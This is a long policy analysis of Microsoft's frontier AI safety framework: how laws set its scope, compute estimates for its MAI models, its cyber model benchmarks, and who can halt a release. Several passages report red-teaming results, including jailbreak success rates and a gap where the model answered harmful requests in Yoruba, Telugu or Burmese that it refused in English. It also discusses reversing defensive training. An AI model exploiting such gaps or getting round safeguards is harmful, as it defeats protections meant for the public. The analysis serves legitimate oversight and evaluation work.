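- The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last two are exactly those that Microsoft's revision added.
- Microsoft's one-third rule for substantial fine-tuning, including its default for unknown compute, matches the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which use it to decide when a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on a provider's duties.
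- Microsoft's 30-day limit for publishing material changes is also California's deadline.

The influence did not always make the framework stricter. Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews, the minimum that California and the Code require, and cited "regulatory obligations" as the reason in its change log. It also lengthened the gap between deeper assessments, but attributed that change to "emerging industry standards".

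It is harder to tell whether the laws changed how Microsoft builds models. Microsoft states in its Transparency Report that its operational policy did not shift. If that is accurate, the laws affected only what Microsoft publishes and promises. The change log also comes from Microsoft, and no outsider has published an account of its internal practice before and after. Still, the new promises matter because a regulator can now hold Microsoft to them.

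### What happens if the legal definitions change

Microsoft ties its framework to models "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws." This keeps the framework in line with the law, but it also lets legislators change the policy's scope without Microsoft revising the text.

The model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold, so Microsoft has to screen the model if it offers it in the EU. The Commission can change that threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the framework would no longer cover the model unless it qualified in some other way, such as through substantial fine-tuning. Microsoft's promise to publish material revisions would not apply, because the framework's text would not have changed. A stricter law would automatically bring more models under the framework.

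The state laws are more vulnerable. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If courts struck down New York's law, the framework would cover the same models, since California uses the same threshold. If they struck down both, the EU's lower threshold would still cover every large model that Microsoft sells in Europe. But without California's law, Microsoft would no longer be under the main American duty to follow the framework, which would again be company policy that no state enforces.

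Fewer safeguards apply to a model that Microsoft never places on the EU market. The EU AI Act generally does not cover a model used only internally, so without the state laws Microsoft might have no legal reason to screen it. This matters because a company could use such a model for AI research before selling anything. Microsoft could avoid the problem by setting its own minimum scope, as it did in 2025, and screening every model that falls under either that minimum or the law.

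### Government testers and the Illinois audit duty

An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, which can include whether it ran the right tests and acted on the results. The two checks complement each other because Microsoft could pass an evaluation of one model while neglecting its procedures for the next.

California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. An audit can reveal a broken promise that no test of a model would show, but it is less useful when the promise is vague. Outside audits and precise thresholds therefore depend on each other. If Microsoft must act on "meaningful" help to attackers, an auditor will be as unsure as Microsoft's own staff about what counts as meaningful.

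Microsoft's agreements with the American and British government testers cover more than testing finished models. Microsoft says its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation includes research on detecting attacks that compromise the workflows of AI agents. Government institutes can draw on security expertise that a private auditor may lack, and they do not depend on Microsoft for their income. But the arrangements are voluntary, and neither body can require Microsoft to submit a model or accept its findings. Microsoft has also set up an alliance of 18 universities to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses. This broadens the range of testers but gives none of them authority over a release.

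### The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer inspection as part of a plan to slow AI development. Herrera reports that Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said his company would do the same, according to Financial Express.

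Evaluators inside a company could see things that a short test before release would miss. They might learn that a team had dropped a difficult test, that a model had behaved badly in training, or that managers had overruled a warning. They would also see models that the company uses internally and never releases. But they could come to share the company's outlook after months among its staff, especially if the company can choose or remove them.

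Microsoft has supported the idea of embedded evaluators but has not committed to it. The Tribune reports that Nadella's post of 13 September backed "embedded evaluators" and efforts to make them "more than just talk". The next day, Suleyman declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft would join any safety pact. He said laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define what the evaluators would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

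These problems hinder a common industry scheme, but they are weaker reasons for Microsoft to wait, because it can admit evaluators to its own offices before its competitors agree on a standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least made a public promise that others can check, but that promise is as voluntary as Microsoft's framework, and either company could withdraw it.

### The White House accord

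On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments for frontier developers. Microsoft did not sign it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it.

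Reports conflict on whether Nadella was there. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* describes him as absent. Stan and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* both place him at the event, which makes his attendance more likely. Microsoft does not appear to have joined since.

The accord calls for each company to have four layers of control, which IANS describes in detail. Microsoft's published policies already cover much of what it calls for.

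| Layer in the accord | Microsoft's closest published commitment |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, including against unintended hacking | The framework's screening, ratings and protections, plus the draft code of conduct for MAI models |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed | Internal audit of the framework |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the safeguards | Outside testing of a model, or outside review of internal tests, as its risk warrants |
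| An independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports | Board oversight, with no committee named in the framework |

Microsoft would have had to add the most at the third and fourth layers. Its framework provides for outsiders to examine a model, but not for an external auditor to examine whether Microsoft's safeguards work as a whole. It also does not guarantee that outside findings will go straight to the board.

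The signatories took on little legal risk. Hindustan Times notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, and Stan reports that it contains no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it a start. According to the text, it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters of regulation could use the accord as a draft for a law, since six companies have already accepted its contents in principle, but opponents could cite it as proof that no law is necessary. Neither side will have much evidence about whether the accord works until a signatory publishes an auditor's findings.

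Microsoft has made its own proposals since then. In October Nadella urged companies to treat AI models as possible "insider risks", to make sure an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task, and to insist on independent audits and incident disclosure. His advice was mostly for organisations that deploy AI, whoever supplies it. On 17 November Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, which will develop open standards for recording and verifying what models and agents do. Customers are to receive evidence they can use with their own security tools. This evidence could help a bank reconstruct an agent's mistake, but it is not an audit of how Microsoft tests a frontier model before release.

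Suleyman came closer to that kind of disclosure on 23 November. The previous day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common standards and shared limits on developing advanced models until researchers can understand and monitor them more reliably. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports that Suleyman fully supported OpenAI's call for transparency and promised to share Microsoft's pre-training progress, as measured on a common evaluation set. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and published a first result, a log-perplexity of 0.819, which is close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

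Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the companies used natural logarithms, 0.819 means that the model was on average about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely options. If companies published such scores regularly, competitors and governments could notice a sudden advance before a model is finished. The scores would not show whether the model can help with a cyberattack or evade human control, and Microsoft would still be reporting on itself unless an outsider ran the test.

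## Whether the framework reaches the models Microsoft now builds

The framework's scope now depends on frontier AI laws, which identify frontier models mainly by their training compute. Outsiders can estimate that figure for two of Microsoft's recent models from public information. Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 and finished pre-training a larger model, MAI-Base-2, by October. In November it announced MAI Code 2, for programming, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, for finding and fixing security flaws. The first MAI models date from 2025, but these four are the best test of whether the framework covers what Microsoft now builds.

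### The compute behind MAI-Thinking-1

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

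MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. According to its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active at a time. The formula counts only active parameters, so 30 trillion tokens of pre-training gives 6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

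The report gives a more exact figure of 34.7 billion active parameters and describes mid-training on a further 3.55 trillion tokens, focused on science, mathematics and code. These figures bring the total to about 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30 percent below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a fourteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California and New York.

Calculating from the hardware figures gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, within about 5 percent of the first estimate. Microsoft AI trained the model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which ran at roughly 20 percent of their rated 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It reports that 90 percent of the pre-training time was productive and that the other 51 hours were lost, which leaves about 459 productive hours.

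Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the score it receives. Microsoft AI gives no compute total for this stage, which would have had to add about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to take the model past the EU threshold. Each training step used 7,040 packed sequences. If every sequence held the maximum 128,000 tokens, a step would use about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and reaching the threshold would take about 16,000 steps. Microsoft AI ran thousands of steps and trained three specialist models along the way, but it started with sequences of only 8,000 tokens, so the early steps used much less compute. Generating the model's practice answers would add to the total.

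The total also depends on whether the training of earlier models counts. When Microsoft AI moved to a new base model, it trained that model on reasoning written by earlier versions to carry over their progress. One earlier model had 23 billion active parameters and also trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that model supplied some of the reasoning and a regulator counted its training too, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore probably below the EU threshold, but not by enough to be certain, and it is well below the American thresholds whether or not earlier training counts.

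### MAI-Base-2 falls between the European and American thresholds

MAI-Base-2 is much larger. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. The log-perplexity of 0.819 that Microsoft published in November appears to be for this model.

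Exame does not give the number of training tokens. With 80 billion active parameters, the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute at about 21 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at about 208 trillion. Microsoft trained the smaller MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, so 21 trillion would be surprisingly few for this model, and 208 trillion would be a sevenfold increase.

The hardware narrows the estimate. If the chips ran at 20 percent of their rated speed, as they did for the previous model, 38 days of training would come to about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to process roughly 55 trillion tokens. The total would fall below 10²⁵ only if the chips ran at less than 8 percent, and would reach 10²⁶ only if they ran at about 76 percent, nearly four times what Microsoft AI achieved on the previous model. Post-training could also bring the total to 10²⁶, but only by using almost three times as much compute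 as pre-training. MAI-Base-2's training compute is therefore almost certainly above the European threshold and below the American ones.

So the framework should cover MAI-Base-2 if Microsoft offers it in the EU, unless Microsoft persuades the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. If the framework does cover it, Microsoft's staff should already have screened the model during and at the end of pre-training. Microsoft does not appear to have published any results, though Exame reports that the model was still in post-training in mid-October, so it may not have had a final rating by then.

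Microsoft plans to license the weights to trusted partners through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. If partners receive their own copies, Microsoft can no longer enforce its protections, so the most important rating for such a release is the model's rating before Microsoft adds them.

On these estimates, neither MAI-Thinking-1 nor MAI-Base-2 is big enough to make Microsoft a large frontier developer under California's law. The state's duty to follow a published framework may therefore not yet apply to the company, unless it has started a larger training run that it has not disclosed.

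Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Microsoft claims that MAI-Base-2 is 4 to 12 times more efficient in pre-training than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. If the claim is right, matching MAI-Base-2, which was trained with 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 1 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with DeepSeek's methods. The American laws would then cover the DeepSeek version but not the equally capable Microsoft one. The range is wide and comes from Microsoft itself, but any real gain in efficiency lets a developer build a stronger model under the same threshold.

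### What Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 for

Most of the safety testing Microsoft AI describes concerns whether the model refuses harmful requests. Its safety researchers and recruited testers tried more than 2,170 scenarios in fifteen rounds, with each scenario a conversation of five to ten turns. Microsoft AI also ran about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering anyway. The simplest techniques succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, and those that adapt to the model's replies 26.8 percent. Both groups of techniques succeeded slightly more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 7.0 and 32.3 percent, even with OpenAI's own safety filters in place.

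Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately and found that it would answer some requests in Yoruba, Telugu or Burmese that it reliably refused in English. In response, Microsoft AI added adversarial examples in the affected languages to the model's training data, which closed much of the gap.

The framework's deeper assessment measures what a model can do before Microsoft adds protections. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be capable of answering them. Microsoft AI's only statement about testing this underlying ability is that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift are "out of scope for this release".

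That sentence appears in the section on the AI Red Team and the vendors, so it may describe only the work assigned to them. Another team could have done a deeper assessment that Microsoft kept private, but the more natural reading is that Microsoft did not run these evaluations before the June release.

Skipping them would not necessarily have broken the framework's rules. If MAI-Thinking-1 was below the legal thresholds, Microsoft may not have had to screen it. If Microsoft did screen it, the model may not have shown the "frontier capabilities" that trigger the second stage. Microsoft AI's own comparison supports the second explanation. Human raters preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in 52 percent of comparisons and MAI-Thinking-1 in 43 percent, with the rest tied.

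Microsoft AI published scores on some of the general abilities that the first screening covers, but it does not present them as a leading indicator assessment. Some of the tests would be unsuitable anyway, because the leading models are very unlikely to score below the framework's 70 percent mark. MAI-Thinking-1, which trails those models, scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 87.7 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, is more informative.

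### What Microsoft has published about each model

The table is based on the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 and on public announcements and reports about the other models. Where an entry is "None found", Microsoft may have done the work and kept the result private.

| Model | Training compute | Leading indicator assessment | Deeper assessment | Risk level | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
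| MAI-Thinking-1 | About 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning | Not reported, though some general benchmarks are public | "Out of scope", at least for the AI Red Team and vendors | Not reported | Red-teaming by unnamed vendors |
| MAI-Base-2 | About 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from hardware | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| MAI Code 2 | Unknown | None found | None found | None found | None found |
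| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Unknown | None found | None found | None found | None found; a third party assessed its predecessor |

MAI Code 2 shows how much the framework's change of scope in February 2026 matters. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI claims that the model reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Advanced software engineering is one of the six abilities in the first screening, and a model can be rated high for autonomy if it can do the vast majority of coding at expert level. The 2025 framework required Microsoft to screen any model that it was optimising for frontier capabilities, and a coding model this close to the leaders arguably qualified. Under the current text, whether Microsoft must screen the model depends on legal scope, and probably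 on a compute figure that Microsoft has not released.

### MAI Cyber 2 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark

In the same announcement, Microsoft AI claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash "beats GPT-6 Astra's quality" on the CyberGym-E2E benchmark, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI placed Astra at its critical level for cybersecurity. If Microsoft's model were as capable as Astra at cyberattacks, Microsoft would have built a critical-level model and offered it to customers without publishing a rating.

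The original CyberGym measures whether a model can write a working proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, for a known software vulnerability, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). CyberGym-E2E measures how well a model discovers real vulnerabilities, according to IT之家's *微软最具性价比网安 AI 模型 MAI Cyber 2 Flash 登场*. Both abilities are useful to an attacker, but an attack also involves getting into a network, moving between machines and avoiding detection, which neither benchmark measures.

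Microsoft's lead is also tiny. IT之家 reports scores of 92.3 percent for MAI Cyber 2 Flash and 91.5 percent for Astra. Microsoft removed 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data, so the scores correspond to about 750 and 744 of the remaining 813 tasks, a difference of six. By the standard-error formula for a benchmark score, each result has a margin of nearly 2 percentage points either way, so the two models are effectively tied.

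The conditions may have favoured Microsoft as well. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), an entry in a software directory, mentions that one model used half the reasoning budget but does not make clear which. The version of Astra that Microsoft tested may also have refused some tasks, in which case its score understates its ability. OpenAI has described a later security model as better than Astra at most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

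### Why a benchmark score is not a risk rating

Fried explains that a model at OpenAI's critical level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The UK AI Security Institute tested something much closer to this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with hardened defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the research domain in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

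The institute gave each model only network access and a goal. Astra had to form hypotheses about the defences, test them, and build or repair its own tools over many hours. The test fell short of a real attack because the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. But it measured the ability to sustain an attack, which a score for finding vulnerabilities does not. Microsoft does not appear to have reported a comparable result for MAI Cyber 2 Flash.

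Its predecessor, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, works inside MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding software flaws, which passes the hardest work to a larger model. Axios reports that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 together scored 95.95 percent on CyberGym, while Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber each scored around 83 percent. Tested alone on the ExploitGym benchmark, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero in all three categories, according to a summary on the website gmagazine. Neither result is enough to rate the model, because the CyberGym score belongs to a two-model system and Microsoft attributes the zeros to training MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for defensive work only.

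A score of zero from a model trained to avoid offensive work is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, unless testers tried to elicit it, because an attacker who obtained the weights could try to reverse that training. IT之家 reports that the newer model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, scored 40.4 percent on WebExploitBench, a test whose name suggests it measures offensive ability, against 38.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

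Low cost can raise the risk too. A model at 2 percent of the price can make 50 attempts for the price of one. If each attempt at an attack had an independent 2 percent chance of success, at least one of the 50 would succeed about 64 percent of the time. Microsoft's comparison uses the cost of running the benchmark offline, which may differ from what anyone would pay in practice. But Microsoft defines the framework's cyber levels only by how much a model helps attackers of different skill, without reference to the cost of that help.

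The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped to found, separates evidence from ratings in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer first specifies the point at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, then decides from the evidence whether a particular model has reached it. For MAI Cyber 2 Flash, Microsoft has published some evidence but no decision. CyberGym-E2E would not qualify for the first screening in Microsoft's framework if other leading models score as high as Astra. Still, the framework lists finding unknown software flaws as an example of a high-rated ability, so a model this good at finding vulnerabilities is a strong candidate for deeper assessment.

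### The limits on access to Microsoft's cyber models

Microsoft restricts who can use these models. MAI Cyber 2 Flash runs only in the company's own security products, including MDASH, where it was due to replace the existing model for eligible customers from mid-December 2026, according to IT之家. Microsoft does not sell it as a general-purpose service that developers can connect to their own software, so an outsider cannot sign up and use it on someone else's network.

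Microsoft gave more detail about the predecessor. TechRadar's *Microsoft introduces its first agent powered cybersecurity model* reports that only approved MDASH customers could use it, in a private preview. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* lists isolation between customers, audit records, and sandboxes without internet access for running code. It also says that Microsoft's AI Red Team evaluated the model and that a third party assessed it independently. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* acknowledges that identifying vulnerabilities is critical for defenders "but dangerous in the hands of cybercriminals".

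These precautions are sensible and resemble what the framework requires for a model rated high. Without a published rating, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft limited access because it judged the model dangerous or because it wants to sell its security products. If Microsoft later decided to offer the model more widely, a high rating would require protections that bring the risk down to low or medium, whereas Microsoft could lift a purely commercial restriction whenever the business case changed.

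### The models a compute threshold can miss

Small specialised models are the clearest gap in the framework's coverage. TechRadar reports that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active. A model with 5 billion active parameters would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach the EU compute threshold, around ten times what Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed the size of MAI Cyber 2 Flash, but its name and very low price suggest another small model.

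The rule on substantial fine-tuning is unlikely to apply to them. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces the model to MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is based on MAI-Thinking-1. If MAI-Thinking-1 is the base, the one-third limit is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 5 billion active parameters would have to train on about 78 trillion tokens to reach it, more than twice as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training and mid-training combined. If the base is MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is the same size, the limit is a third as many tokens as Microsoft used to train it. That could still be trillions of tokens, far more than a specialised fine-tune normally needs.

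The laws might still reach a small model if a regulator also counted the compute used to train the larger model it was derived from. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters and MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion, so Microsoft must have altered the larger network or used it to help train a smaller one. If the larger model's compute counted, a small model derived from MAI-Base-2 would be above the EU threshold from the start. It is not publicly known whether MAI Code 2 or MAI Cyber 2 Flash is derived from MAI-Base-2. The European Commission could also use its power to designate a smaller model.

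The framework's plan to use slow connections to protect critical models also works less well for small models. At the same numerical precision, the weights of a 137-billion-parameter model take up about a twentieth as much space as MAI-Base-2's, so a thief could copy them about twenty times faster.

Microsoft replies that its general programme covers every model it builds, whether or not the framework applies. The evidence for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash supports this. Microsoft writes in the model card that its responsible AI policies shaped decisions throughout training, testing and deployment. The company also trained the model for defensive tasks, had it tested and restricted access to it. Microsoft can also fairly argue that a small defensive tool for vetted customers does not need the same treatment as a general-purpose model that anyone can use.

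Such models therefore get some oversight. But the general programme does not require a rating of low, medium, high or critical, and a model outside the framework's screening may never get the test that would reveal a high or critical capability. Microsoft could close most of this gap for cyber models by extending the framework's screening to any model it designs to have a tracked capability, whatever its training compute. It would then give MAI Cyber 2 Flash an initial screening because of the model's purpose, and a rating if the results called for one.

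## Who can stop a Microsoft release

When Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, a new model could reach Microsoft's customers only if OpenAI agreed to supply it and Microsoft agreed to put it into a product. From 2021, the two companies also had a joint process for reviewing the safety of new models. Microsoft trains, tests, hosts and sells its first-party models itself, so no second company can block their release by refusing to agree.

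Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. But the Commission would normally use these powers after the model was on the market, and people inside Microsoft decide whether to release it.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described the joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or public pledge required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Their teams gave the board detailed documentation of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The review also included finding out what the model could do. Several frontier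 models, including GPT-4, went through this process.

Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside a finished product, where it could add protections and measure their effect. An OpenAI model in a Microsoft product therefore had to pass OpenAI's checks, the joint board and Microsoft's product review.

Neither company appears to have publicly named the joint board's members or said what happened when the two sides disagreed. Microsoft's paper describes reviews but doesn't mention a veto. The best evidence that the board's approval mattered comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.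 It is unclear whether the joint board had rejected the other two or had not yet decided.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, according to the same summary, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. The test reportedly took place in 2022, before GPT-4's public release in March 2023. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the deployment one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. Their other reasons included complaints from senior staff about his management.

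The test exposed a weakness in the joint board. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could run it without waiting for approval, so the board could stop a deployment only if both companies cooperated. OpenAI's directors had not heard about the test, so they could not object to it. The test was less serious than a full launch, and it does not seem to have caused any reported harm.

The board has probably lapsed, although neither company appears to have announced its end. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework does not mention it, and neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out who advises on releases and who oversees risk. OpenAI has also been free since April 2026 to sell its products through any cloud provider, so a board shared with Microsoft alone would no longer suit all of its releases. The board might still operate privately for OpenAI models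 in Microsoft's products, but there is no sign that it has ever reviewed an MAI model.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has since gradually given a committee of its own directors the power to stop its releases. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI announced in December 2023 that its leadership would decide on releases after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, and that the board could reverse those decisions. In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) listed Altman, the chief executive, among the directors leading the committee, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

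Altman left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its members included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general.

In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI reached understandings with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. This put the committee's power on a firmer basis, because OpenAI had now made a promise to state officials, who can sue. The committee is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which gives it some distance from the business whose releases it can stop.

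Formal power does not guarantee effective oversight. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. She described growing doubts at the time of the firing about whether the non-profit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict concerned Musk's claims, not how well the board had overseen safety. The events McCauley described also took place before the committee existed.

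California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, a committee with the power to halt releases did not prevent serious failures.

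The committee has no authority over models Microsoft builds. Microsoft also appears to have no comparable understanding with any state about who can halt an MAI release.

### The Executive Officers' decision

Under its framework, Microsoft leaves the final decision to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the model's risk ratings from before and after Microsoft added protections, together with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to make the case that:

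- the protections have reduced the model's risk to low or medium;
- the model's marginal benefits outweigh any risk that remains;
- the protections and documentation allow Microsoft to deploy the model in a secure and trustworthy way.

The officers must also judge whether staff, in preparing the recommendation, made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks. This matters because the officers depend on evidence from staff, and a weak attempt to bring out the model's abilities could produce a reassuring rating even if nobody falsified anything.

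Only the condition about risk levels depends on the framework's thresholds. Microsoft does not define "marginal benefits" or specify who must benefit. The officers could count a benefit to the public, such as finding software flaws before criminals do, or one mainly to Microsoft, such as making Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, cheaper to run. The framework also has no procedure for when safety staff oppose a release that the model's developers want.

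Microsoft does not name the officers in the framework. One clue is the Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's 2023 paper describes as bringing leaders together to settle difficult questions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, co-chaired the council. *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Smith still held his post at Microsoft in September 2026, when the company also put him in charge of its communications department. He is the more likely of the two to be one of the framework's Executive Officers, but this is an inference. If it is correct, one executive helps approve Microsoft's riskiest models and also oversees what the company tells the public about them.

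The delegates are a bigger uncertainty. The framework requires the experts who decide whether to involve outside evaluators to be independent of the team that developed the model, but it does not require this of a delegate who approves a release. The officers could therefore delegate the decision to someone in the division that built the model. Nothing public suggests that they have, but Microsoft could rule it out with one sentence.

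The officers may also never see some models. They receive documents from the deeper capability assessment, so a model that doesn't reach that stage can go through the general programme instead. This may have happened with MAI-Thinking-1. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that its product groups had their own corporate vice presidents accountable for responsible AI, who worked with a central Office of Responsible AI. If this is still the case, a division's own executive may have considerable influence over models below the framework's threshold.

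### What Crampton, the auditors and the board can do

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the framework, but it gives her no vote on individual releases. The officers could make her their delegate, and she may influence their decisions in other ways, but Microsoft has not publicly given her a veto.

Internal auditors can check whether staff followed the procedure. They are independent within the company and could find a missing test or an approval given without enough evidence. But they usually review past work, and the framework does not require them to approve a model before its release.

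Microsoft's framework mentions only "board oversight", but the directors of an American company can generally instruct its managers, so Microsoft's board could presumably order them to hold back a model. The board would need to know about the problem in time, and the framework does not require the officers to notify it before they approve a model rated high or critical without protections. Such a requirement would add very little work.

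Employees can also report concerns, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. They may be the first to notice that a test was poor or that managers ignored a result. Employees cannot stop a release themselves, but their reports can prompt someone else to act.

### The people who build the models

In March 2026, Nadella merged Microsoft's consumer and commercial Copilot teams into one organisation covering the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, Microsoft 365 apps and AI models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. Jacob Andreou took charge of the Copilot experience and reports to Nadella. Suleyman gave up most of his Copilot duties to focus on building models.

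Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026) reports that Microsoft had been preparing the change for about nine months and that the renegotiated OpenAI contract made it possible. The preparations would have begun around July 2025, before the companies signed the October agreement.

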